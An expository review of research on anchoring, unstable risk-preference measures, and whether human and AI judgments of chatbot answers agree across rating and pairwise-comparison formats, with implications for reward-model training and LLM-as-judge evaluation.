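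Ioannidis and colleagues compared 19 papers in which people priced things for real stakes. The number had a sizable effect on prices where it was informative or might have seemed so, and essentially none where it was obviously random. But all the results for obviously random numbers came from two papers, one by Fudenberg and colleagues and the other by Ioannidis and colleagues themselves. Their explanation, that the number affects prices when people take it to be informative, is plausible, but other differences between those two papers and the rest could also explain the result.

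The largest body of data on real payments comes from *Anchoring in payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016), which reports 16 field studies in which 21,997 customers chose how much to pay. Anchors moved payments, and low anchors moved them more than high ones. The difference between two anchors' effects depended less on the distance between them in money than on how many people's payments lay between them. If most people would pay between $2 and $15, suggesting $5 rather than $12 should change what they pay, but suggesting $105 rather than $112 should not.

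The table compares the results, mostly as Ioannidis and colleagues compiled them. A ratio of 1 means that the anchor had no effect.

| Study | People | What they priced | Source of the number | Prices after high numbers relative to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Goods, to buy | Social security number | 1.71 |
| Maniadis, Tufano and List | 116 | Unpleasant sound | Experimenter's question | 1.29 |
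| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Goods, to buy | Computer | 0.99 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 117 on average, 3 results | Goods, to buy | Social security number or cards | 1.30 |
| *Anchoring in payment* | 1,383 on average, 14 results | Pay what you want | Suggested amounts | 1.13 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 316 | Wine, to sell | Die | 1.05 |

In real transactions, then, a high anchor seems to raise prices by between nothing and about a third. The effect is much more robust in numerical judgments generally. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of numerical judgment, puts the average difference between high and low anchors at about 0.8 standard deviations, and the difference remains large after a correction for publication bias. But it also finds weaker or absent effects when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake.

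A contractor rating chatbot answers usually has no money at stake on each rating, and the numbers she sees are rarely random. She could take a slider's default position, a worked example with a score of 4, or the quality of the first answer as guidance. The null results from Amsterdam and UCLA are therefore less reassuring about ratings than about wine. Ratings also lack a familiar unit like the dollar. Ariely and colleagues point out that arbitrary levels would have been no surprise if they had asked people to value the sounds in points, because people know what a dollar buys but not what a point is worth. Written instructions give some meaning to the scores on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, but raters still have a much weaker sense of what a score means than of what a dollar buys.

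### Two excellent fits

Suppose two groups of people price five wines that a critic has graded from 1 to 5. Just before pricing, the first group considers a low number and the second group considers a high one. The second group's prices are exactly double the first group's.

| Critic's grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, low anchor | $7 | $9 | $12 | $15 | $18 |
| Average price, high anchor | $14 | $18 | $24 | $30 | $36 |

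A developer fits a straight line to each group's prices. The first line is $3.80 plus $2.80 per grade, and the second is $7.60 plus $5.60 per grade. Each line accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the average prices it was fitted to, and each puts all ten pairs of wines in the right order for both groups. But a shop that wants to stock only wines worth at least $20 would stock none if it used the first line and three if it used the second.

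Testing either model on more people from its own group would not reveal the problem, and pooling the groups equally would give a third answer, with two wines above $20. A stable set of values would produce orderly responses, but other processes produce them too. In 1962, the economist Gary Becker observed that consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would still, on the whole, buy less of a product when its price rose.

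The doubling is close to the largest price gap between the MBA students with numbers above the median and those with numbers below it. If the high anchor raised prices by 13%, as in the pay-what-you-want studies, only the best wine would cross the $20 line, at $20.34, and at 5%, none would. A small anchoring effect therefore mainly distorts results for items near a cut-off, and a developer can estimate the distortion by counting those items.

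### Order and level

The two wine models show that a scorer's ranking can transfer even when the level of its scores does not. If the developer converted each group's prices into wins and losses and trained a Bradley-Terry model on them, the two groups' records would be identical. The anchor would then do no harm, but the model would have no information about dollar amounts such as $20.

To recover the price level, the developer could add a $20 bill as a sixth item. The low-anchor group would rank the bill above every wine, and the high-anchor group would rank it between the second and third grades. The price level is therefore also a ranking, but of the wines against a different kind of item. Anchors change that ranking more easily than the ranking of the wines against each other.

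Ariely and colleagues found the same thing without money. They asked 59 people at Berkeley whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or listen to the sound. The question specified one minute of the sound for half of the people and three minutes for the other half. Afterwards, the longest sound that people would accept to avoid the drink averaged 82 seconds in the first group and 162 seconds in the second. So a typical person offered two minutes of the sound would choose the drink if first asked about one minute, but the sound if first asked about three.

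After one of the sound experiments, 90 students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The anchor had no detectable effect on the noise's rank, so an anchor seems to shift only the particular exchange that the question was about.

Asking people directly about the cut-off may not solve the problem. When the 44 students heard their first sound, 55% said they would listen again for 10 cents and 73% said they would for 90 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. By the third sound, the figures were 41% and 82%. People became sensitive to the amount only after they had answered some questions about it, and by then the first number had already shaped their prices. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or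 bad, even after sampling it. Thumbs-up ratings rely on people having that sense.

Some uses of a reward model, such as best-of-n sampling or choosing which of two drafts to show a user, need only the order of the scores. Filtering out answers below a fixed score, or deciding whether any draft is good enough to send, depends on the level of the scores. Comparing last year's average rating with this year's also depends on the level if different people did the rating or the instructions changed.

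Reinforcement learning falls in between, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result, but changing the gaps between scores does. The high anchor doubled those gaps along with the prices. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal chatbot as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The chatbot would still favour the same answers, but more strongly than the developer intended.

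A developer could subtract each rater's average from her ratings to remove differences in how generously raters score. But if one rater happened to receive better answers, this would treat her higher ratings as generosity and remove a real difference in quality. A finer correction would estimate how easily an anchor sways each rater and adjust her ratings accordingly. However, Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures of susceptibility are too unreliable to identify who is easily swayed.

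## One person's attitude to risk measured by many tasks

Willingness to take risks seems easier to measure than susceptibility to anchors. Most people have some idea whether they are cautious or bold, and economists and psychologists have devised dozens of measures, which they often use interchangeably. If each person has a single attitude to risk, someone who is bolder than her neighbour on one measure should usually be bolder on the others. Psychologists use the term convergent validity for the extent to which measures meant to capture the same thing correlate with one another.

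The Basel-Berlin Risk Study tested this on an unusually large scale. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a total of 39 measures in a single day. They used three kinds:

- Tasks (nine measures). In one, people pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. In others they chose between lotteries, turned over cards or reacted to traffic scenes. Seven of the eight tasks offered real money.
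- Questionnaires (22 measures). People rated their willingness to take risks in general, or in areas such as driving and health, and said how likely they would be to do things like white-water rafting.
- Reported behaviour (eight measures). People said how much they smoked, drank, gambled and so on.

Each participant earned 120 Swiss francs or €80 for the day, plus a small bonus that depended on one randomly selected task. Six months later, 109 of the Berlin participants repeated the measures.

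### How far the measures agreed

The table shows the average correlation between two different measures, after the researchers had removed differences due to age, sex and city.

| | Questionnaires | Reported behaviour | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | .20 | .13 | .06 |
| Reported behaviour | .13 | .18 | .03 |
| Tasks | .06 | .03 | .08 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .08 means that the bolder of two people on one task is also the bolder on another about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also ranked all 1,507 people on each task and averaged each person's ranks. The averages bunched in the middle, almost as tightly as they would have if the ranks were random. If people had ranked similarly on every task, the averages would have spread out from the boldest person to the most cautious.

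Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, R, similar to the general factor of intelligence. Their model splits each score into parts:

score = a × R + b × F + remainder

F stands for a specific factor that only some measures share, such as those about health or finance. The weights a and b differ from measure to measure. R and seven specific factors together accounted for 31% of the variation in scores. R alone accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Similar models of intelligence account for about 50%.

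R explained a substantial part of the differences between people on several questionnaires and in some reported behaviour, but little or nothing on the tasks. The tasks shared only a specific factor for choices between lotteries. When the researchers kept only the measures most closely tied to a factor, 13 of the 39 remained, and none of them was a task. Yet people's scores on R were very stable, with a correlation of .85 across the six months, higher than for all but one of the other factors and measures.

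### Looking for consistency behind the scores

People could have consistent preferences even if their measured attitudes to risk correlate weakly across tasks. Suppose a woman particularly dislikes losses. She will look cautious in a task with losses and bold in a task without them, but a model that estimated her dislike of losses could predict both. Mellers and colleagues similarly hoped to explain both choosing and pricing with the same underlying preferences.

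Pedroni, Frey and colleagues looked for such values in the same dataset, in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017). They considered two standard theories of how people choose. In expected utility theory, people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and distort the probabilities. According to Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Pedroni and colleagues did not find that each person followed the same theory in every task. People's risk-taking also varied substantially across six tasks, even after the researchers allowed for measurement error and skill with numbers.

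The models' parameters, such as a number for how strongly someone dislikes risk, were little more consistent across tasks, and a University of Basel summary describes their consistency as poor. *Risk Preference is a Relatively Stable Personality Trait* (2017), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people's strategies differed markedly with features of the task, such as whether it resembled a game or presented risks more abstractly. A better model might still recover a person's values whichever task they do, but neither of the two theories economists use most did so.

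Holzmeister and Stefan asked whether people notice that they behave differently from task to task. They gave 198 students four tasks. In one, a student collects boxes from a grid of 100 at €0.50 a box, and loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Someone who cares only about the average payoff collects 50. In another, the student picks one of six options, including a sure €9 and an even chance of €7.50 or €12. A student who collects 50 boxes and takes the €9 seems indifferent to risk in the box task but gives up 75 cents of average payoff to avoid a mild gamble in the other.

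The students' implied preferences matched in fewer than half of the comparisons between two tasks. Simulated people who drew their answers at random from the students' choices varied about as much. But the students' ratings of how risky their choices were tracked the differences, so Holzmeister and Stefan argue against simply calling the behaviour inconsistent. The ratings give their argument some support, because they show that the students understood their choices. However, even a student who stopped collecting boxes at a random moment could see how much risk she had taken, and she might not make the same choice again.

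They also point out that a disagreement between two tasks can't show whether preferences are unstable or procedure invariance has failed, because testing either assumption this way requires assuming the other. Repeating the same task helps, because it keeps the procedure fixed.

### Noise or dependence on the task

Retest correlations set a rough ceiling on how well two measures of risk attitude can correlate with each other. If the measures differ only by noise, they should correlate with each other about as well as each correlates with its own retest. For example, someone who answers at random will be as inconsistent on a retest as she is between tasks. But if she is reliably bold with balloons and reliably cautious with lotteries, she will act much the same when she repeats either task, and the difference between the tasks will remain.

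In the Basel-Berlin study, the average retest correlation for tasks was .46. If only noise kept the tasks from agreeing, they would have correlated with one another at about .46, but they correlated at .08. The expected correlation was probably higher than .46, because real changes in attitude over six months lower a retest correlation but don't affect two tasks done on the same day. When Frey and colleagues corrected every correlation for noise, the correlations rose, but the gap between tasks and self-reports remained.

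The newest evidence covers far more measures. Bagaïni and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running surveys with 358 measures of risk preference. Because people had answered the same questions at many different intervals, the researchers could separate noise from real change. They modelled the retest correlation after t years as

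r(t) = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − sᵗ))

where c is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s sets how much of the changeable part persists from one year to the next. With no gap between the tests, the correlation equals the reliability, so any shortfall from 1 is noise. A further decline over time is change. If reliability is .6, c is .5 and s is .8, for instance, the correlation falls from .60 at the start to .54 after a year and .33 after ten.

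The table sets each kind of measure's agreement with itself beside its agreement with other measures of the same kind.

| | Retest after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Agreement with similar measures (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Agreement with similar measures (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | .68 | .20 | .61 | .41 |
| Reported behaviour | .65 | .18 | .60 | .21 |
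| Tasks | .46 | .08 | .25 | .20 |

In the surveys, the tasks agreed with one another almost as well as their reliability allowed, so noise could account for most of the disagreement between them. In the Basel-Berlin study, noise could account for only a small part of the disagreement. This may be because nearly all the survey tasks concerned money, in investments, gambling or insurance, while the Basel-Berlin tasks ranged from lotteries to balloons and traffic.

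Noise cannot explain why tasks and questionnaires agree so little in either source. Given the reliabilities Bagaïni and colleagues estimated, the two could correlate at up to about .39, but correlations between different kinds of measure were around .1 or lower. Pairs of more reliable measures did not agree much better. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in the correlations between measures, while whether two measures covered the same area of life explained 11% and whether they were the same kind of measure explained 7.5%.

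Researchers can also reduce noise by measuring each person more than once. In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) did this with 4,282 Dutch people and used the repeated measurements to estimate correlations without random error. Correlations between tasks rose from .20–.45 to .30–.88, while correlations between tasks and questionnaires rose only from .09–.26 to .11–.39.

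Two smaller studies averaged people's repeated answers. *External Validity of Risk Elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2025) followed 161 people for two weeks, giving them tasks and questionnaires on alternate days. Averaging over the days made each measure much more stable but only slightly improved agreement between measures. Averaging improved agreement more in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025), which used gambles whose odds were vague or disputed. In one method, people gave the sure sum they considered as good as the gamble, and in the other, they gave the exact probability they considered as good. The two methods correlated at .05 to .29 with one answer per task, and at .36 to .67 with seven answers averaged. Simple choices between two gambles still correlated weakly with both methods (.09 to .36), though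 these choices were also the least repeatable answers.

Noise therefore explains much of the disagreement between similar tasks but little of the disagreement between tasks and questionnaires. Some of what looks like noise may also come from a person's mood or strategy on the day of testing. Frey and colleagues found that combining several lottery tasks from the same day into one factor did little to improve stability over six months. Combining them should have helped if each task's errors were independent, but would help less if mood or strategy that day had affected all the tasks.

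### What the tasks and questionnaires measure

The tasks may still disagree because they measure different things. The balloon task rewards learning when to stop, while a lottery rewards arithmetic. In the Basel-Berlin study, people who were better with numbers took slightly more risk in the lotteries, but otherwise cognitive ability explained little. Frey and colleagues also suggest that people construct a different preference in each task because the wording, display and rules differ so much. That fits the strategy changes Pedroni and colleagues found, although neither study varied one cue at a time to see which mattered.

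Small stakes are a less convincing explanation. Most participants in the Basel-Berlin study could win or lose only €10 or 15 francs on the tasks, so they may not have tried hard. But they earned nothing extra for their questionnaire answers, which agreed better.

Answers to different questionnaires might agree because people answer them all from the same self-image, whether or not it is accurate. Someone who thinks of herself as adventurous would give similar answers in May and November, and her self-image might also bias her reports of past behaviour. On this view, R reflects a stable self-image, which may differ from a person's actual attitude to risk.

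Other people's opinions provide one check. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, in which descriptions by people who knew the person correlated at about .5 with self-reports but only about .1 with tasks. Official records are a better check. Bokern and colleagues linked their participants' answers to Dutch register data on savings, investments, debt and self-employment, and added survey questions about handwashing and social distancing during the pandemic. Every questionnaire measure was related to at least six of these seven behaviours, but no task was related to more than three. People who scored one standard deviation higher on stated willingness to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to hold investments.

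This makes a purely imaginary self-image unlikely, but it does not show that people consulted a preference. The wealth records date from January 2020, some months before the survey, so a woman who already owned shares could have remembered buying or holding them and concluded that she was fairly willing to take financial risks. Her answer would then predict her behaviour well because it summarised what she had already done. That may be good enough for a developer who wants to predict behaviour in situations similar to those people remember.

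The tasks' poor record may be partly due to what researchers have used them to measure. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) measured prudence and temperance as well as risk aversion in 658 adolescents. Under expected utility theory, risk aversion corresponds to a negative second derivative of the utility function, prudence to a positive third derivative, and temperance to a negative fourth. Prudence and temperance were strongly related to the adolescents' behaviour outside the laboratory, so incentivised tasks can predict real behaviour when researchers measure the right features of people's choices.

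### What many measures share

Many measures together can predict well even when any two of them agree poorly. Suppose that each questionnaire score consists of a part common to all the questionnaires and a part of its own, and that any two scores correlate at .20, the average in the Basel-Berlin study. One score then predicts another at .20, but the average of 22 scores predicts a new one at about .41, because averaging mostly cancels out the separate parts. This raises the accuracy of picking which of two people is bolder on the new questionnaire from 56% to 63%. The average also correlates at .92 with the common part itself. Transfer from one measure to another can therefore fail even when the part that many measures share does transfer.

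Pooling measures helps predict a new measure only to the extent that the new one shares what the pooled measures have in common. R extended from questionnaires to reported behaviour, but both are self-reports, and R hardly extended to the tasks. A developer who collected ratings of chatbot answers on 22 slightly different scales could also extract a very stable common score, but part of that score might still come from the act of rating.

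These correlations also concern differences between people, whereas an ordinary reward model pools its judges and learns differences between answers. Averages over people can be much more stable than individual answers. When 268 of the participants in one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments returned after nine days, their answers to one of the probability questions correlated at only .20 with their earlier ones, but the average barely moved, from 45.0% to 44.3%. But averages can still differ between tasks. In Holzmeister and Stefan's experiment, the four tasks gave considerably different estimates of the students' average attitude to risk, as well as of each student's own.

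## Rating and comparing the same chatbot answers

Developers sometimes train on ratings of chatbot answers as if they were choices, treating an answer rated 5 as chosen over one rated 4. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the first direct test of whether feedback on language models transfers between ratings and choices. The models they used have long been superseded, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's chatbot answers.

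Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged 500 pairs of these answers. Thirteen workers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the answers in each pair, with the option of calling a tie. Four people judged each item, and everyone had the same guidelines about accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged about 42,000 pairs both ways. It made each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order.

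### Ties and contradictions

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs of answers, both for people and for GPT-3.5. This figure includes pairs where one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The table separates these cases from outright contradictions.

| | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
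| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

When people judged the answers, rating and comparing both produced a winner for 41.5% of the pairs. The two formats picked opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, which is about 70 of the 208 pairs where both produced a winner, or one in three. With so few pairs, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 41%. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, it was 38%.

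A tie does less harm to a reward model than a contradiction, which trains the model in the opposite direction. Bansal and colleagues dropped tied comparisons before training because the usual Bradley-Terry loss can't use them, so ties only reduce the amount of training data.

Even so, the agreement was weak. People's ratings and comparisons matched on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of judgments with the same shares of ties and wins. Where both formats produced a winner, they matched 66% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated judgments.

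### How much of the disagreement is noise

Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so the contradictions could come from the change of format or the change of people. The main results include no baseline for how often one person repeats the same judgment in the same format. Bansal and colleagues did check a fourth person's comparisons against the verdict of three others, and these matched only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, human ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time.

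Noise alone could produce about this much disagreement between the formats. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, and that anyone using either format picks it 70% of the time. The majority of a panel of three will then pick it 78% of the time. Two separate panels will agree on 66% of pairs, even though the format makes no difference in this example. Bansal and colleagues found the same figure for pairs where both formats produced a winner. One person will agree with a panel 61% of the time, which is also close to their result. A mixture of less noise and a real format effect would fit the numbers too, so we can't tell from them how much the format matters.

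Noise on this scale is realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated 75 chatbot comparisons after three days preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ratings may be noisier still. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected both ratings and comparisons for 612 pairs of images. Annotators agreed with one another more in direct comparisons than in comparisons inferred from their ratings (a kappa of 0.373 against 0.306, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

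The contradictions also tended to involve answers with closer ratings, as expected from random error. People's ratings of the two answers differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats favored the same answer, and by 1.28 when they favored different ones.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether their result depended on which three of the four people they counted. The result varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. But any two groups of three share at least two people, and the test never compared one group's choices with another's in the same format. Splitting the four people who compared each pair of answers into two groups of two would have given a rough baseline.

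A third format, in which annotators saw both answers together but rated each from 1 to 7, makes the disagreement harder to interpret. On 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different preference from ratings of the same answers shown alone, although the scale was the same. Seeing the other answer may have changed what people noticed, but any two sets of judgments this noisy, with this many ties, might also differ on nearly 60% of pairs.

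The best evidence that people judged differently in each format is their explanations, which the researchers collected for 50 instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling", with a long list of rules. Neither answer contained a blank. People who rated each answer on its own listed the rules it broke, and gave the plainer answer a 4 and the longer one a 2. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, one of them because it "manages to make a riddle out of it". This resembles the tactic Slovic described, where people ignore what the options have in common. Both answers had failed the task, so people could ignore that and choose the more entertaining one.

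That single example, with a handful of judges, doesn't establish a general rule. Bansal and colleagues summarise the difference as people rating denser answers higher but preferring accuracy when they compare. In the peeling example, though, the people comparing favoured the denser answer. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the answers people preferred in comparisons were not longer on average than the ones they rejected, and higher-rated answers were not longer than lower-rated ones.

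### Training in one format and judging in the other

To test transfer directly, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two answers or by rating each one separately. Win rates counted a tie as half a win.

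When people judged by comparing, randomly chosen Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time. The rating-trained model raised this to 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 points, and the comparison-trained model raised it to 45.1%, a gain of 11.2. When people judged by rating, the rating-trained model gained 5.0 points and the comparison-trained model gained 4.3.

Each reward model did better than the other when the judges used the format it had learned from, but the rating-trained model led by only 0.7 points, or about four prompts out of 553, while the comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points. If the two win rates were independent, chance alone could move the gap between them by up to about 6 points in either direction. Ties and the use of the same prompts probably make this margin smaller. The 0.7-point lead therefore provides no evidence that training on ratings is better when people judge by ratings, and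 even the 5.9-point lead is near the edge of what chance could produce.

The comparison-trained model lost most of its advantage when the judges switched to ratings. Ties explain a little of the loss, because ratings produce more ties, and ties pull win rates towards 50%. At the tie rates from the first experiment, this effect would shrink a gain of 11.2 points to about 9.6, still far above 4.3. Sampling error could explain more of the loss, and the human results alone can't rule it out.

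The same pattern appeared in several more experiments where GPT-3.5 did the judging. The table shows how far ahead the comparison-trained model was in each format. A negative number means the rating-trained model was ahead.

| Judge | What the researchers changed | Lead when judged by comparisons | Lead when judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Main experiment | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | A different network (RoBERTa) as reward model | +3.4 | −5.7 |
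| GPT-3.5 | The same network, with ratings converted into comparisons before training | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Alpaca fine-tuned on the chosen answers | +1.3 | −1.0 |

The experiment with converted ratings rules out the training method as the explanation for each model's advantage in its own format. In the main experiment, the rating-trained model learned to predict a number and the comparison-trained model learned by the Bradley-Terry rule, so the advantage might have come from that difference. With converted ratings, both models learned by the same rule, and each still did better in the format of its original judgments. These extra experiments aren't fully independent, since two of them share a comparison-trained model and GPT-3.5 supplied both the training judgments and the verdicts.

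An own-format advantage is a problem for anyone choosing between training methods. A developer who tests both reward models with comparisons would conclude that comparisons are clearly the better training data. If she tested them with ratings, she would find little difference, or the opposite. However, both reward models beat random selection whether people rated or compared the answers, so much of what the models had learned was useful in both formats.

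### Six formats from one reward

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, reached a more encouraging result by simulating the judge. They used ten control environments, including simulated walking robots and driving on a motorway, where a known formula gives the true reward. From that reward they generated six types of feedback:

- Ratings from 1 to 10 of short stretches of behaviour.
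- Comparisons between two stretches.
- Demonstrations of good behaviour by an expert agent.
- Corrections, which replace a stretch of behaviour with a better one.
- Descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations and actions.
- Comparisons between two such groups.

To simulate a rating, for instance, they added up the true reward over a stretch, giving later rewards less weight, and divided the range of totals into ten equal bands. To simulate a comparison, they picked the stretch with the higher reward and left out pairs with nearly equal rewards. They then trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback and used each model to train an agent.

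Every type of feedback could produce a useful reward model, and comparisons had no general advantage. Descriptions and comparisons between groups usually worked best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Some types of feedback produced agents that matched the expert in three environments, but in others, including the swimming task, the agents fell well short of one trained on the true reward.

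This shows that learning from several formats is technically feasible when a single reward generates all the judgments, but whether people have such a reward is disputed. Metz and colleagues' simulated judge satisfies procedure invariance by design, apart from the detail that each format leaves out. Their noise tests keep this assumption because they add random errors to the underlying reward or to the feedback drawn from it. None of these errors makes the judge weight features differently when rating than when comparing. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation rests on simple assumptions and call for experiments fitted to real human feedback.

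The simulation also helps in interpreting Bansal and colleagues' results. Its agents performed differently when trained on different types of feedback, even though all the feedback came from the same reward. Some formats carry more information or tolerate noise better, so a comparison-trained model beating a rating-trained one does not by itself show that people's preferences change with the format. The stronger evidence is that the size or direction of the lead depends on the format the judges use.

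Combining formats doesn't guarantee an improvement, even when they share one underlying reward. When Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models, the resulting agent matched the best single format in one running task but did no better than the average format in a walking task.

### AI judges that score and compare

Developers increasingly use language models instead of contractors as judges, to rank chatbots and supply training data. An AI judge can answer the same question dozens of times with no memory of its earlier answers, which makes the missing baseline easy to measure.

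Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, with the order varying at random. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the same model's majority verdict for that pair. This instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs, with each model's rate above 20% for eight pairs and 6% or less for at least half of the 29.

The same models also scored each answer separately out of ten. Their average scores for the two answers in a pair typically differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the models often chose a clear winner when comparing the answers directly. Yagubyan takes this to mean that comparisons exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. Comparisons might also reveal real differences too small to show up in the scores.

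Coarse scales explain part of the conflict between scores and choices. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 10,800 pairs, using a five-point scale. Scores conflicted with choices on 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28% for GPT-4o, again counting ties in only one format as conflicts. The researchers then asked for scores out of 100 and, instead of taking the single score a model printed, averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving one answer a 4 and a 40% chance of giving it a 5, while another answer has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The model will most often print a 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. These changes reduced conflicts to 15% for Llama and 23% for GPT-4o. More than a third of Llama's original conflicts, and about a fifth of GPT-4o's,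 therefore came from how the researchers recorded the scores.

When one answer is clearly right, scoring answers separately may produce many ties but few reversals. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five AI judges on 403 pairs in which one chatbot answer used a person's history appropriately and the other did not. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they scored the right answer higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and scored the wrong answer higher in about 1%. When they compared the two answers directly, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time. A developer could convert the separate scores into choices with few contradictions, but would lose over a third of the pairs to ties.

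Judges have much more trouble when the answers are close and no single criterion decides between them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 models two sets of answers to 650 questions. Six chatbots of very different ability each wrote one answer per question for the easy set, while a single chatbot wrote all six for the hard set. The researchers checked whether the judge preferred the answer with the higher average score in a direct comparison, and separately measured how often its verdict changed when they reversed the order of the answers.

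| Judge | Scores match choices, easy set | Scores match choices, hard set | Verdict changes with order, easy set | Verdict changes with order, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 40.3% | 22.1% | 57.3% |

GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its choices most often in both sets. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most stable of the 13 models when the order changed, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least stable, but on the hard set Gemini's scores matched its choices less often than Llama's did. A judge can therefore be relatively consistent within one format without being consistent across formats. Ties may again explain some of the mismatch, because when a judge gives two good answers the same score, its scores cannot match its choice between them.

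Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. To test this, they had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. Its verdicts then changed with the order of the answers only 16% less often, so changing criteria can't explain most of the instability. The shifting criteria look similar to people constructing their preferences, but this doesn't show that the same kind of process is behind both.

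Twenty graduate students also judged the comparisons. Their verdicts differed between the two orders for 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. But different students saw each order, so these figures combine order effects with ordinary disagreement between people.

None of this makes comparisons the correct standard for checking scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that comparisons are more prone to biases towards longer answers or answers in a particular position, while separate scores can miss subtle differences. The order of the answers should not matter, so a developer can largely cancel its effect by asking in both orders and averaging the results. Averaging a score and a choice is harder to justify when each reflects different qualities of the answers.

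Moving from comparisons to scores causes a separate problem. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score single images, using pairs in which one image was labelled better. With a Bradley-Terry objective, the scores moved towards the two ends of the scale. The objective keeps rewarding a wider gap even after the order is right, and because each pair has one fixed label, no opposing votes limit the gap. The researchers changed the objective so that it stopped rewarding wider gaps once the better image led by a set margin.

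### Whether close calls matter

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that most of this inconsistency is less serious than it looks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the penalty by exactly the gap between the two scores, for example by 0.1 for a close pair or 3 for a distant one. The model predicts a nearly even split on close pairs, so inconsistency is expected there, and such reversals do little to distort a ranking built from many comparisons.

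They tested this with six AI judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for ease of reading, and 200 student essays. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Judges that were more consistent on the pairs people had placed furthest apart also tended to reproduce the human ranking better (rank correlation .90). Consistency on the closest pairs was only weakly related to how well they reproduced it (.25). One small model, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings were about equally close to the teachers' (correlations of .68 and .69).

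This is a good reason not to reject a judge for overall inconsistency, and it applies to the human results too. Many of the contradictions that Bansal and colleagues found may involve answers of nearly equal quality, where either verdict would do little harm.

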